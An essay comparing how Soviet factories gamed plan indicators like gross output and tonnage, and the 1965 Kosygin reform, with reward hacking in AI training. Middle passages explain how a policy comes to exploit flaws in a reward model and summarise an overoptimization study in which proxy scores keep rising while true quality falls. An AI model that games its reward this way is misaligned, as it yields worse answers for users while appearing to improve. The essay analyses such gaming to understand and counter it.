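# Soviet reforms of factory success indicators compared with methods for protecting AI reward signals from gaming

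## How factory plans and AI rewards come to be gamed

From the end of the 1920s the Soviet Union ran its industry by plan. It had no market to show which factories were doing useful work, so the state judged each enterprise by numbers such as tons of steel or rubles of output. These numbers were called success indicators, and the enterprise's bonuses depended on them. Similarly, AI developers give a model's outputs a score, called a reward, and adjust the model so that outputs with high scores become more likely.

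Soviet factory indicators and AI rewards are both proxies, meaning measurable stand-ins for what somebody wants. Planners wanted goods that people and other factories could use, and AI developers want correct and helpful answers, but neither is easy to measure directly. Gaming means raising the proxy in ways that do not serve its purpose, and in AI training it is usually called reward hacking. Soviet planners spent decades repairing their indicators, and AI developers have arrived at repairs that look rather similar. Whether the Soviet record can guide AI developers depends first on how the gaming comes about.

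### From Gosplan to the factory

Soviet plans passed down through several levels. The Politburo of the Communist Party set priorities, and Gosplan, the state planning agency founded in 1921, turned these into production targets for the ministries, each of which ran a branch of industry. A ministry divided its target among its chief directorates, which divided theirs among the enterprises (individual factories, mines and mills). Soviet leaders occasionally reorganized the upper levels. In 1956, for example, Gosplan handled only long-term planning and a separate commission drew up the current plans, according to the CIA's *Management of the Soviet Industrial Enterprise* (1956).

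The plan at each level was the sum of the plans one level below. A ministry met its target only if its factories met theirs, so the officials who supervised a factory had their own reasons to want good figures from it.

The factory drafted its own plan to fit objectives the centre had already set, and final approval usually came several months after the start of the period it covered. The plan set the quantity, quality and assortment of production, the materials and fuel the factory could use, the number of workers and the total wage bill. The state fixed product prices, and the ministry or chief directorate generally drew up the contracts with customers. Formally, then, output was one of many targets a director had to meet.

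Output became the main target for two reasons. The first was that the centre lacked information. No office in Moscow could know which customer needed which thickness of steel sheet. The P2P Foundation's *Soviet Central Planning* traces the system's perverse incentives to the centre's inability to process such detail, which led it to issue aggregate targets instead. In industry these were usually set in rubles at fixed plan prices (Harrison, *Forging Success*, 2010). The main ruble target before 1965 was gross output (*val*), the value of everything an enterprise produced, including unfinished goods, whether or not anyone bought it. For many products the planners also set physical totals, in tons, pieces or ton-kilometres. Western economists called all these figures "success indicators", as Nove did in *The problem of "success indicators" in Soviet industry* (1958).

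Citing Joseph Berliner's 1957 study of Soviet managers, Harrison reports that a director whose monthly output fell one percentage point short of the plan lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 per cent of basic salary, and in individual cases up to 200 per cent. The management team shared in the gains, and repeated failure could end a career. The threshold at 100 per cent of the plan mattered as much as the size of the bonus, because a director just below it at the end of the month had a strong reason to produce the last few tons and much less reason to care about their type or quality. Customers could do little about substandard deliveries because they often could not prove the fault and depended on the same supplier the next month.

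### Thick steel, heavy chandeliers

Soviet enterprises could game gross output targets because unfinished goods counted toward them. Drawing on almost 14 years as a researcher at a Gosplan institute in Ukraine, Fyodor Kushnirsky points out in *Soviet Planning* (1982) that an enterprise could meet its plan while finishing too few products and piling up half-made ones. Suppose a machine factory has a target of 100 million rubles but completes machines worth only 92 million. It can still fulfill the plan by showing another 8 million in castings and part-built frames. Managers built up a reserve for this purpose by estimating unfinished goods low when the plan was being drawn up and high when they reported results.

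Physical totals distorted output in other ways, depending on the unit. The British economist Alec Nove gathered examples in his books on the Soviet economy. Steel sheet was too thick and heavy because the plan was in tons, and a mill that accepted orders for thin sheet risked missing its target. Glass was too heavy and paper too thick for the same reason. Road haulage had targets in ton-kilometres (the weight of a load multiplied by the distance it travels), and lorries made useless journeys to meet them. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained of heavy chandeliers, which were planned in tons, and over-large sofas, which were the furniture industry's easiest way to fulfil a plan in rubles. Ruble targets also favoured costly materials, because their price counted towards the value of the product.

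Quotas could also hold back new technology. According to Time's *Pitfalls In the Planning*, Soviet industry reportedly could not replace corrosion-prone cast-iron pipes with plastic ones, because the pipe quota was set in tons and any factory that switched to the lighter plastic would have immediately fallen behind.

Nove himself called his examples "semi-anecdotal", and most of them lack quantities. *The Product Mix* (Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman, 1962) reproduces a July 1955 speech to the party's Central Committee in which Premier Nikolai Bulganin gave figures for one case. The Ministry of Ferrous Metallurgy had beaten its 1954 plan for rolled metal by 173,000 tons, but it fell short by 155,000 tons of special steel sections, which were scarce, 85,000 tons of rolled wire and 25,000 tons of rolled wheels. Those shortfalls total 265,000 tons, so the ministry's mills must have exceeded the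 plan for other kinds of metal by about 438,000 tons. Bulganin said that the ministries making heavy machinery, machine tools and electrical equipment had also beaten their overall plans while missing important items within them.

These figures are what one would expect if total tonnage counted for more than the output of each product. But Bulganin did not blame the tonnage target in that passage, and a shortage of the right rolling equipment could produce similar figures.

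Nove also warned against reading too much into such complaints. Soviet authorities used publicity selectively, so a burst of criticism could mean that they had decided on a campaign, or that somebody wanted to discredit a minister. A workforce of half-trained former peasants would have spoiled a good deal of work under any system, and the economy did function. Nutter and colleagues quote the warning at length but call it too strong, since Soviet industry really had favoured quantity over quality. The two positions are not far apart. Distortion was common and followed the indicators, but we cannot tell from a collection of cases how much of total output it spoiled.

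The nail factory is the best-known case, but the evidence for it is the weakest. In the usual telling, a factory with a target in pieces made masses of tiny nails, and when the planners changed the target to weight, it made a few enormous ones. The enormous nail comes from a cartoon in the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil*, apparently from 1954, in which cranes hold up a single nail the size of a factory hall. A worker asks who needs it, and the manager answers that this doesn't matter because the plan has been fulfilled. In 1957 *Newsweek* told the story about a real nail factory, at Kuibyshev on the Volga, which it said had switched from all small nails to all large ones and never made medium ones. That version is physically possible, but it appeared some three years after the cartoon, and *Newsweek* may have been passing on a joke. The P2P Foundation calls the nails a popular anecdote,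 which seems right, and Bulganin's rolled steel is better evidence.

### Gaming and fraud

A mill that rolled thick steel sheet to meet its plan was gaming the plan but not lying, because it did produce the tons it reported. Soviet managers also committed fraud through *pripiski* ("add-ons"), fictional goods that they added to plan reports. Harrison (2016), in *pripiski (plan fraud)*, ranks the common methods by risk. The safest was to run down stocks that the planners did not know about. A riskier one was to report work in progress as finished, which required the buyer to sign for goods that had not arrived. Meeting the quota with inferior materials or to inferior standards, which Harrison calls quality shading, falls between fraud and gaming, because the quantity was true and only the implied quality was false.

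In a Soviet meat campaign of the late 1950s, officials met targets both by sacrificing later output and by reporting false figures. Khrushchev wanted the country to match the United States in meat per person by 1965, which meant raising deliveries from 8 million to more than 20 million tons a year. Aleksei Larionov, the party chief of Riazan province, promised spectacular increases and at first reported them. Some of the meat was real, but farms produced it by slaughtering their stock on a massive scale, including horses, which left smaller herds for later years. Provinces also inflated their totals by counting the same deliveries several times. The affair became a public scandal in January 1961, and Larionov shot himself.

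Planners can use the courts against fraud, because fraud leaves a false statement behind. Harrison found in the archives that of 249 people whom Soviet prosecutors charged with plan fraud between October 1946 and January 1947, the courts convicted 242. But a director who made heavy chandeliers to meet a target set by weight had told no lie, and an auditor who weighed every chandelier would find the report correct.

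### Rewards, policies and reward models

A similar gap can open in AI training between the number being measured and the purpose it is meant to serve. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, assigns a probability to each possible output. It receives a prompt and produces a response, and some procedure scores the response. The training algorithm then shifts the probabilities slightly towards responses that scored well and away from those that scored badly. It repeats this process many times.

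A chess program can be scored by the results of its games, but a summary or a piece of advice has no such result, and having people mark every response would cost far too much. Developers therefore collect a limited number of comparisons, in which people choose the better of two responses, and use them to train a second model, called the reward model, to predict such judgments. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which the policy is trained to increase during reinforcement learning. The people who made the comparisons play no part in this stage, much as the customer for steel sheet played no part in the ministry's tonnage plan.

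Suppose the reward model scores long answers slightly too high because the people who compared responses preferred the longer one in most pairs. Training then makes long answers more probable, even if the policy has no intention of exploiting the error and no representation that length is irrelevant. Because the algorithm strengthens whatever scores well, a mistake in the reward model that nobody would notice in ordinary use can come to dominate the policy's behavior. Overoptimization is training past the point where higher proxy scores go with better real results.

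Researchers had often seen this happen before anyone measured it carefully, because measuring it takes huge numbers of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. It had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The gold model compared pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher, and produced 100,000 comparisons. The researchers kept back a tenth of these for checking and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against a proxy and tracked the gold score, which played no part in the optimization.

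They optimized the proxy score in two ways, reinforcement learning and best-of-*n* sampling. Best-of-*n* sampling leaves the policy unchanged. It generates *n* responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so a larger *n* means harder optimization. Under both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose for a while, levelled off, and then fell.

To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues needed a measure of how far optimization had gone. They used the KL divergence, which is zero when the optimized policy gives every output the same probability as the starting policy did, and grows as the two part ways. Write *d* for its square root. The gold score, set to zero at the start, then fits these formulas:

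- best-of-*n*: gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Roughly, α represents the gain from optimization and β the loss that builds up as it continues. Both depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, *d* = α/β. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, if the formula holds that far out. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing data up to *n* = 1,000, and it still fitted when they later ran the experiment up to *n* = 60,000.

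Improving the proxy, with either a larger reward model or more comparison data, raised gold scores, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. Gold scores for policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores, even though the larger policy might be expected to exploit a flawed reward model more. This comparison is limited because it covers only two sizes. The researchers also tried a KL penalty, which deducts reward for moving away from the starting model, and in their setup it worked much like stopping training early.

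The policies and reward models belonged to the GPT-3 family, which the models of 2026 have far surpassed, so no one should expect the same peaks in a current system. The gold model was also only a stand-in for human judges. Its falling score shows a proxy diverging from the process that labelled its data, but human judges, who disagree with each other and make mistakes, might diverge from a proxy sooner or later than that. The experiment still establishes that optimizing for a proxy can improve the real result at first and later make it worse, even when nothing changes except the amount of optimization.

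### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, states that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao and colleagues quote it at the start of their paper. Harrison (2002) writes in *Economic Growth and Slowdown* that when an indicator is used to control behaviour, the resulting behaviour will distort the indicator. He calls Soviet production statistics a strong illustration, because officials at all levels used them both to steer the economy and to judge success. According to official figures, Soviet net material product in 1987 was 10.8 times its 1950 level, while the CIA estimated that gross national product was 5.8 times its 1950 level. The two totals cover slightly different things, so gamed and invented output cannot account for the whole difference, but it is one reason economists did not take the official series at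 face value.

The adage runs together two kinds of failure that are worth keeping apart, and the mathematics in Gao and colleagues helps. Let the proxy score be the true value *X* plus some independent noise *Z*. Anyone who picks outputs for their high scores will partly be picking lucky noise. If both quantities follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, the share of an output's lead on the proxy that is real equals

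Var(*X*) / (Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*)),

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. When the noise varies as much as the true value does, an output that scores 10 points above average is on average 5 points better. The proxy overstates the gain, but it never points the wrong way: a higher score still means a better output. Since the gold score in the experiments did eventually fall, simple noise of this kind cannot be the whole explanation.

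Tonnage targets in the Soviet steel industry could reward mills for making sheet that was less useful to customers. A ton of two-millimetre sheet covers half the area of a ton of one-millimetre sheet, so it is worth less to a customer who needs to cover an area and has no use for the extra thickness. While a mill has idle capacity, a higher tonnage target may well bring more steel that customers can use. Once the easy gains are gone, the mill can add tons only by making the sheet thicker, which leaves this customer worse off. This is an interpretation, as nobody has a gold score for the Soviet steel industry. But the usefulness of the steel would rise and then fall, as the gold score does in the AI experiments, which suggests why planners could be satisfied with an indicator for years before it failed.

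Anyone who finds a measure being gamed like this can respond in four ways. One is to replace the measure, as the Soviet government did under Premier Alexei Kosygin in 1965, when it switched from gross output to sales revenue so that goods no purchaser had accepted would stop counting. Another is to keep the measure and add a second one, such as a quality target beside the output target or another reward for whatever the first one misses. A third is to add an independent check, such as an inspector who does not answer to the factory or a test kept out of the model's training. The last is to keep the measure but reduce the pressure to maximize it, by tying less of the director's pay to the final percentage point or ending the training run sooner.

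To replace or supplement a measure, a planner has to know what the old one left out, which Moscow did not know. Easing off the pressure to raise a measure is possible without knowing where its flaw is, but it requires knowing when to stop. Gao and colleagues could see where the gold model's score peaked because the model could score responses without new human judgments. A developer working with real people can see that the proxy score is still rising, but has to pay for new human judgments to find out whether the answers are still improving.

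## How the 1965 reform replaced gross output with sales and profit

The Soviet public debate about replacing gross output began on 9 September 1962, when the party newspaper *Pravda* printed "Plan, profit, bonus", an article by Evsei Liberman, a professor in Kharkov. Baydakov and Mau, in *Three attempts at market reform of the Soviet economy*, treat two of that year's troubles as the background to the article. In June, rising food prices had set off workers' protests in the southern city of Novocherkassk, which the authorities put down by force. The country had also long exported grain, but that year it became a net importer for the first time.

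Under the *Liberman Proposal* (Liberman, 1962), the centre would give each enterprise only a few binding targets, chiefly what to produce and when to deliver it. Managers would draft the rest of the plan, since they knew where their factories had spare capacity. Bonuses would depend on profit, and planners would judge profitability against the norm for each branch of industry, which would stay the same for years. New products would have flexible, temporary prices to cover the early costs of making them. The state would keep its main tools for controlling the economy.

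Managers had reason to hide spare capacity, because they could expect a harder plan the next year if they revealed it. A better indicator alone would not have solved this problem. The stable norm addressed it by letting a factory that improved keep the benefit, as long as the norm did not change.

Many economists thought Liberman gave profit too large a role and feared that this would end central planning. In September 1964 Khrushchev assigned a commission to work on reform proposals, but it first met on 16 October, after he had lost power. Kosygin, the new premier, presented the government's plan a year later.

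### Kosygin's case for counting sales

In *On Improving Industrial Management*, a speech to the party's Central Committee, Kosygin (1965) proposed replacing gross output with a measure that counted only the goods an enterprise had sold. A factory making poor goods would have trouble selling them and miss its sales plan, so it would have to attend to quality. He pointed out that the same factory would have fulfilled its plan under gross output.

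The argument holds only if customers can refuse bad goods. Kosygin seems to have recognized this, because he also called for stronger contracts between enterprises, under which a supplier that broke its obligations would normally compensate the customer for its losses.

Kosygin did not think a sales target was enough. Sales totals do not show which goods the economy needs most, so central planners would still set targets for the most important products. A factory can also sell a great deal while wasting labour and materials, so it would have targets for profit and profitability (profit per ruble of capital used). The reform dropped the old target for unit cost. According to the CIA's *Reform of Soviet Industrial Management* (1966), that target had led managers to cut costs at the expense of quality. Kosygin expected profit to work better because it reflects sales volume and prices as well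 as costs.

The main changes were these:

| | Old system | After 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Gross output; quantities of principal products | Sales revenue; quantities of principal products |
| Labour | Wage fund, average wage, number of workers, labour productivity | Wage fund |
| Finance | Unit cost; payments to the state budget | Total profit; profitability; payments to and from the budget |
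| Investment and supply | Investment, new technology, materials and equipment | Major investment, new technology, materials and equipment |

The CIA estimated that an enterprise had 30 or 40 targets, including minor ones, under the old system and about ten under the new. Kushnirsky reports that the Council of Ministers also cut its list of planned products to 615 by 1968, half as many as in 1964.

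Some reformers wanted to drop the wage fund (the total an enterprise could pay in wages) as well. Kosygin called this premature. Wages largely determined how much people had to spend, and the state had to keep that in line with the supply of consumer goods. Managers could now decide how many people to employ, but the state still limited the total they could pay in wages.

### From profit to bonuses

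Before the reform, the state gave enterprises their buildings and machines free, so managers asked for as much as they could get. Kosygin complained that some bought equipment they had no use for just to spend their allotted money. The reform introduced a capital charge, an annual payment to the state on the value of an enterprise's fixed and working capital. The standard rate was 6 per cent.

Suppose a factory has capital of 50 million rubles and makes a profit of 8 million, so that its profitability is 16 per cent. It divides the profit in this order:

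1. It pays the capital charge, which at 6 per cent comes to 3 million.
2. It pays interest on its bank loans and any other fixed payments, say 0.5 million.
3. It puts money into its three incentive funds, say 1.5 million.
4. It hands most of what is left, here up to 3 million, to the state budget as the "free remainder".

The first of the three funds paid bonuses to managers and workers. The second paid for housing, nurseries, holiday homes and other social spending. The third, the production development fund, paid for new equipment the enterprise chose itself, and received part of the money set aside for depreciation. Kosygin expected the development funds to reach about 4 billion rubles in 1967, compared with the 720 million that industry had spent for similar purposes in 1964 from its own funds and bank credits.

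Factories paid for the funds out of profit, but profit determined the size of the funds only indirectly. The rules set the bonus fund as a percentage of the wage fund, and that percentage rose with the growth of sales (or, in some branches, of profit) and with the level of profitability. If the factory in the example has a wage fund of 10 million rubles and has earned a rate of 8 per cent, its bonus fund is 800,000 rubles. The social fund also depended on the wage fund, while the development fund was a percentage of the value of fixed capital.

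Kosygin also wanted to stop managers from bargaining for easy plans. The old bonuses had mainly rewarded overfulfilment, which made a low target valuable. Under the new rules, an enterprise would earn relatively less for exceeding its plan than for promising the same results in the plan, so a manager who expected to sell 105 million rubles' worth of goods had a reason to say so in advance. The norms were to stay fixed for several years, as Liberman had wanted. In his later book *Economic Methods and the Effectiveness of Production*, Liberman welcomed the result and wrote that the sales target put production "under the economic control of purchasers".

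### The first results

Kosygin reported the results of a trial in road haulage. About half of all truck journeys in the Soviet Union were made empty, and annual targets for reducing them had achieved little. In May 1965 five haulage organizations in Moscow and Leningrad began working with fewer targets and keeping a larger share of their profits. Over four months they cut empty runs by 15 per cent, carried 34 per cent more freight and more than doubled their profits. They also sold trucks they did not need. But five organizations overseen by the Council of Ministers are not a representative sample, and Kosygin himself warned against expecting the same results everywhere.

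Industry began converting to the new system in January 1966 with 43 enterprises. By the middle of the year about 700 had converted, according to an article by the American economist Gregory Grossman, reprinted in the House Subcommittee on International Trade's *The Fiat-Soviet Auto Plant and Communist Economic Reforms* (1967). Profits at the converted enterprises were almost 25 per cent higher in 1966 than in 1965.

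The Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko supported the reform but did not trust this figure as a measure of its effect. Fedorenko (1967), in *Problems of Raising Efficiency*, points out that the government had converted the most efficient enterprises first, so comparing them with the rest of industry proved little. The first 43 had needed healthy profits, stable finances and good products to qualify. Isolating the reform's effect would have required knowing how fast the same enterprises' profits had grown in 1964 and 1965, after allowing for changes in prices and products, but Fedorenko could not find the data.

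He had other doubts. In its first months under the reform, an enterprise could sell off surplus stocks and idle equipment, but only once. Profits might also have grown because the enterprise had received more capital, even if the return on that capital had fallen. Individual plants reported different causes for their higher profits. At the Kosino knitwear factory, lower costs accounted for 69 per cent of the rise in profit and higher sales for 28 per cent. At four machine-tool enterprises, higher sales accounted for 86 per cent. A group of engineering plants attributed three quarters of their gain to lower costs, mainly because they could not get enough metal and parts to produce more.

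The growth figures for the whole economy are also inconclusive. Baydakov and Mau put growth during the 1966–70 five-year plan at between 3.5 and 5.5 per cent a year and credit the reform with speeding it up. But Hewett (1984), in *Soviet Central Planning: Probing the Limits of the Traditional Model*, gives an average of 5 per cent a year for the first half of the 1960s, before the reform. On those numbers, any acceleration was modest, and there may have been none. Only a few hundred enterprises had converted by mid-1966, so the reform can hardly explain much of that year's growth.

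### Buyers who could not refuse

Kushnirsky, who published *Soviet Economic Planning, 1965-1980* (1982) after emigrating, thinks the hopes for sales revenue as an indicator were unrealistic from the start. Purchasers still depended on their suppliers for the next delivery, so they accepted whatever terms they were given. The State Arbitration Committee heard thousands of complaints about broken contracts every year, and the purchaser was always the injured party.

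Consumers had more freedom to refuse goods, but by then the factory had already sold them. A clothing factory sold its coats to the state trade network, which received many of its goods through the central supply system regardless of demand. If shoppers didn't buy the coats, the shops eventually cut the price or wrote them off.

Sales revenue was therefore nearly the same as gross output minus unfinished goods. That was an improvement, but it fell well short of what Kosygin had promised. An AI developer who rewards a model for answers that users accept depends on those users in the same way. If they cannot tell a sound answer from a merely plausible one, or have no alternative, their acceptance adds little information.

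Electricity and gas producers pushed extra energy on their customers. A power company that was behind on its sales plan in December tried to sell other enterprises as much as it could. Customers in a market economy would have objected to the bill, but Soviet enterprises had much weaker reasons to economize, and Kushnirsky describes the result as great waste. The authorities abolished sales revenue as a binding indicator for the electricity and gas industries only in 1974–75, after the world energy crisis.

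### Costly materials and rising prices

Like gross output, sales revenue rewarded factories for using costly materials. For example, a factory might choose between two machines that each take 1,000 hours to build. The first contains 4,000 rubles' worth of purchased parts and sells for 10,000 rubles. The second contains 10,000 rubles' worth and sells for 16,000. The factory adds 6,000 rubles of value in either case, but the second machine brings in 60 per cent more sales revenue for the same work.

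Kushnirsky reports that managers turned to work that used a lot of materials and energy, or many finished parts from other enterprises. Machine-builders benefited most. Enterprises could exceed their plans in rubles while producing fewer items than the plan required. A profitability target should have discouraged some of this, since expensive materials do not in themselves raise profit, but the CIA found that among the first 43 enterprises, the sales target often counted for more in deciding managers' bonuses. One enterprise improved the quality of its goods without receiving higher prices, and its profitability fell. It still paid substantial bonuses because its sales had risen sharply.

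Rising prices also helped. The state fixed prices, but a factory could favour the products on its list whose prices had gone up. Between 1975 and 1980 the average price of machine tools rose by 42.5 per cent, trucks by 43.7 per cent, and forges and presses by 28.7 per cent. Planners deliberately underestimated such increases because they believed a low planned price would help hold down the real one. As a result, average prices for groups of goods were usually 0.5 to 1 per cent above the plan, and for some goods they were far above it.

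A factory whose prices were only 1 per cent above the planned level could fulfil its sales target with about 99 per cent of the planned goods, and the last percentage point could decide the bonus. Kushnirsky's figures do not show how much of the price growth came from gaming, because a more expensive truck may also be a better one, and the reformers had intended better products to sell at higher prices.

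Profit was open to the same objection. If the price committee set a high price relative to cost for one product and a low one for another, the more profitable product was not necessarily the one customers needed more. In the garment industry, the best enterprises were about four times as profitable as the worst. A garment factory's sales growth depended on the quality and price of the fabric it received rather than on how well the factory worked.

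### Surplus workers and idle machines

Enterprises that converted in 1966 employed 0.8 per cent fewer people than planned, which Fedorenko said had not happened for many years. He believed they would have shed more workers if the bonus fund had not depended on the wage fund.

A factory with a wage fund of 10 million rubles and a bonus rate of 8 per cent has a bonus fund of 800,000 rubles. If it dismisses a tenth of its workers, its wage fund falls to 9 million. Even if the saving raises profitability enough to lift the bonus rate to 8.5 per cent, the bonus fund shrinks to 765,000 rubles. A manager would therefore hesitate to dismiss workers, and might even overstate the number needed when the next plan was drawn up. The effect was probably weaker than Fedorenko suggests, because fewer workers would share the smaller fund and each one's bonus would rise slightly.

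The rule for the development fund was harder to defend. A factory that sold idle machines raised its profitability and so earned a higher percentage for the fund, but the percentage applied to a smaller stock of capital. If fixed capital falls from 40 million rubles to 35 million while the rate rises from 1 to 1.1 per cent, the fund drops from 400,000 rubles to 385,000. This loss is not offset by sharing the fund among fewer people, so the factory has less to spend on new equipment.

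In the 43 enterprises that Fedorenko examined, sales of surplus equipment came to only 0.1 per cent of the value of fixed capital. He attributed this only partly to the formula. Most machines were underused rather than wholly idle, and a factory that sold one might be unable to get the tools or spare parts it had occasionally made with that machine. Buyers could also be hard to find. The CIA describes one enterprise that failed to sell its unwanted equipment because the State Bank would not lend anyone the money to buy it.

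The capital charge was supposed to have the opposite effect by making idle machines expensive. For a profitable enterprise, the order of payments largely prevented this. If the factory in the example sells machines worth 5 million rubles, its capital charge falls by 300,000 rubles. But the incentive funds have their own formulas, so most of the saving ends up in the free remainder, which goes to the state anyway. Kushnirsky says the free remainder was sometimes eight to ten times as large as the charge. An enterprise in that position could keep its surplus machines at almost no cost to its own funds.

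The charge could hurt enterprises with little profit, but the state tended to soften its effect. In the first quarter of 1966 some of the less profitable enterprises paid as little as 3 per cent instead of 6, and others received help from the budget. An enterprise that failed to fulfil its plan also kept at least 40 per cent of its planned bonus fund. Fedorenko objected to this, although many workers regarded the bonus as part of their normal pay.

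Managers also kept bargaining for easy plans. *Making Socialism Work* (Nealy 2022) opens with the 1974 Soviet film *Premiia* ("The Bonus"), in which a building-site foreman refuses a bonus on behalf of his brigade. He has worked out that management got its targets lowered so that it could easily overfulfill the plan and collect the bonus. The film is not evidence of how often this happened, but its makers evidently expected the audience to recognize the practice.

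### Prices, supplies or politics?

Some defects of the indicators had obvious remedies, such as calculating the development fund on a base that did not shrink when a factory sold machines. But gaming was not the only problem, and Kushnirsky rejects the idea that the right formula would have made the economy work. Nobody who used additional labour, materials or machines bore the risk of wasting them, and he thinks no bonus for meeting targets could replace that risk.

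Other economists blamed fixed prices. Fedorenko observed that after 1965 the government admitted it could not plan every product from Moscow, but still fixed hundreds of thousands of prices there, often for years at a time. He wanted the government to set only the most important prices and to revise them whenever it changed the plan for those goods.

Grossman explained in 1966 why fixed prices would undo the reform even if everyone carried it out in good faith. When the price of steel is too low, factories want more than there is, so the authorities have to ration it. They must also make sure that it gets made, and because some kinds may not be worth making at a low price, they order mills to produce particular quantities. Such orders multiply, and before long the centre is again making most of the important decisions. Letting the price rise would prevent this, but the government feared inflation,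 and Kosygin had promised that retail prices would change only downwards.

Rationing also weakened the reform directly. An enterprise with money in its development fund still had to obtain equipment through the central supply system, so it might have nothing to spend the money on. Kosygin had spoken of moving to ordinary wholesale trade once goods became more plentiful, but they did not become plentiful enough. Kushnirsky defends the planners for keeping rationing, arguing that their limited attempts at decentralization had not produced good results and that scarce materials were safer under central control where nobody was held responsible for waste.

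The ministries had their own reason to interfere because, as Hewett points out, the centre still judged them by their factories' output, above all of major products. A minister whose enterprises improved quality but produced less would have been in trouble. The reform limited the number of formal targets a ministry could set, but the ministry could still dismiss a director, control the director's bonus, and grant or withhold favours. By the early 1970s the ministries had recovered the powers they had lost in 1965.

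Baydakov and Mau quote Kosygin as saying that Gosplan and the Ministry of Finance had "in essence, ruined economic reform". They also cite family recollections that Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, expected even limited economic freedom to "lead to chaos". There was ideological discomfort with profit too, and the Soviet text *Economic Reform* complained that suspicion of it was hindering the five-year plan. Mikhail Gorbachev similarly told the Politburo in June 1987 that the reformers of 1965 had not acted thoroughly or quickly enough. He was about to give enterprises new freedoms, and Western economists were still studying the 1965 reform, as Vladimir Kontorovich did in *Lessons of the 1965 Soviet Economic Reform* (1988).

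Political retreat cannot explain all of the reform's problems, because many appeared while it was in force. Suppliers had more power than buyers from the beginning, and the bonus formula discouraged dismissals in its first year. In June 1966 the CIA forecast that the benefits would be disappointing, and gave central control of supplies and inflexible prices among its main reasons. Grossman expected a gradual return to central control, though he thought the sales target and the capital charge might survive. These early forecasts deserve more weight than explanations made afterwards. But the CIA and Grossman also expected officials to obstruct the reform, so the accuracy of their forecasts does not show which cause mattered most.

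Rationing and fixed prices seem the most basic of these causes because they undermined the new indicators themselves. Rationing left buyers unable to refuse goods, so sales were a poor sign of usefulness, and fixed prices made profit a poor sign too. Politics shaped the reform earlier than accounts of a later betrayal suggest, since the government chose from the start to keep rationing and fixed prices. Giving them up would have meant open inflation and a much smaller role for the planners.

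### Hewett's case against partial reform, and Shchekino

Hewett concludes from the 1965 reform and its successors that partial reforms of the Soviet system should be expected to fail unless there is strong evidence to the contrary. The parts of the system supported one another. Prices did not reflect demand, so planners had to set quantities and needed managers who put quantity first. If a reform changes only managers' bonuses, the demands from the ministries and the supply system stay the same. If it gives managers freedom but leaves prices alone, they will make choices that look wrong to the central authorities, who will step in to correct them.

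He adds that leaders usually gave way when they put a reform into practice. Directors would support the principles and then explain why their own factory needed an exception, often with good arguments. The reduced capital charges of 1966 fit this pattern, as do the special prices that planners calculated in the coal industry just to guarantee enterprises a minimum bonus fund. Workers also stood to lose, because a thorough reform would have threatened secure jobs and stable prices.

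This is a persuasive account of why the pieces did not work separately, but it does not show that a complete reform would have succeeded. Baydakov and Mau compare the 1965 reform with the New Economic Policy of the 1920s and Gorbachev's perestroika, and conclude that market mechanisms and Soviet political rule were incompatible. Perestroika went much further than the 1965 reform, and the economy collapsed. But three reforms in such different circumstances are too few to generalize from with confidence, and by Baydakov and Mau's own account, growth was faster at the start of all three.

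The Shchekino chemical works, in the Tula region south of Moscow, is evidence that the Soviet system could change. In August 1967 it began an experiment that removed the penalty for shedding workers. The works received a fixed wage fund, and when it managed with fewer people it could use part of the savings to raise the pay of those who stayed. Nealy traces what happened to the first 1,000 employees it released, the method's second stage in the 1970s, and its spread to other factories. He argues that many features historians associate with flexible production under capitalism were already present in Soviet factories by the mid-1960s, and he disputes the common argument that the Soviet system was too rigid to adapt to computerized production.

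The experiment suggests that Fedorenko was right to look for a fault in the incentives, since a factory that could keep the savings found workers it could do without. It does not refute Hewett, who was writing about prices, ministries and the planning hierarchy, because Shchekino changed none of these. Politics partly limited how widely the experiment could be copied. Kushnirsky recalls that party authorities opposed layoffs from the beginning, and that the Central Committee took control of the process and let only a few selected enterprises experiment. Elsewhere, the ban on layoffs and strict control of average wages left managers with little reason to promise higher productivity.

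## How planners added and corrected indicators

The 1965 reform was unusual because it reduced the number of indicators. When Soviet planners found a fault in the output target, they more often kept it and added another for costs, labour productivity or the mix of products. Sometimes they also changed how they counted output.

A second target has little effect if nobody's pay depends on it. In the 1930s, Soviet enterprises had an assortment plan, which set how much of each grade of a product they should make. In *Prices, Planners, and Producers*, Harrison (1998) found from the archives of Gosplan and the Soviet statistical office that rewards followed the ruble output plan instead. Some branches credited their enterprises with one average price for several grades. If good plywood takes twice as much work as poor plywood and both count as 100 rubles, a factory can meet its plan with much less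 effort by making the poor kind. In 1934 the regulators replaced the single price for plywood with five prices, graded by quality. This changed the output figure that rewards were based on, so it affected even directors who ignored the assortment plan.

### The "unchanged prices of 1926/27"

Prices rose fast in the 1930s, so a factory could have met a ruble target simply by charging more. By one reconstruction, the general price level at least tripled between 1928 and 1937. Planners therefore valued output at the "unchanged prices of 1926/27". A lathe that had sold for 5,000 rubles in 1926/27 still counted as 5,000 rubles of output in 1935, whatever the customer paid. These prices were used only to set plans and judge results, not to buy or sell goods.

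The method worked fairly well for old products. Harrison compared three samples of about 30 products each, before and after officials revised the price lists in the mid-1930s, and found no significant upward drift.

New products were harder to price, because a machine first made in 1932 had no 1926/27 price. The enterprise worked one out itself, using the price at the start of mass production or the average for the first three months, when costs were highest. Suppose a new pump costs 3,000 rubles to make at first and 1,500 once the workers have learned the job. The factory still gets credit for 3,000 rubles for each pump, so it can fulfil its plan with far less effort by making pumps than by making an older product.

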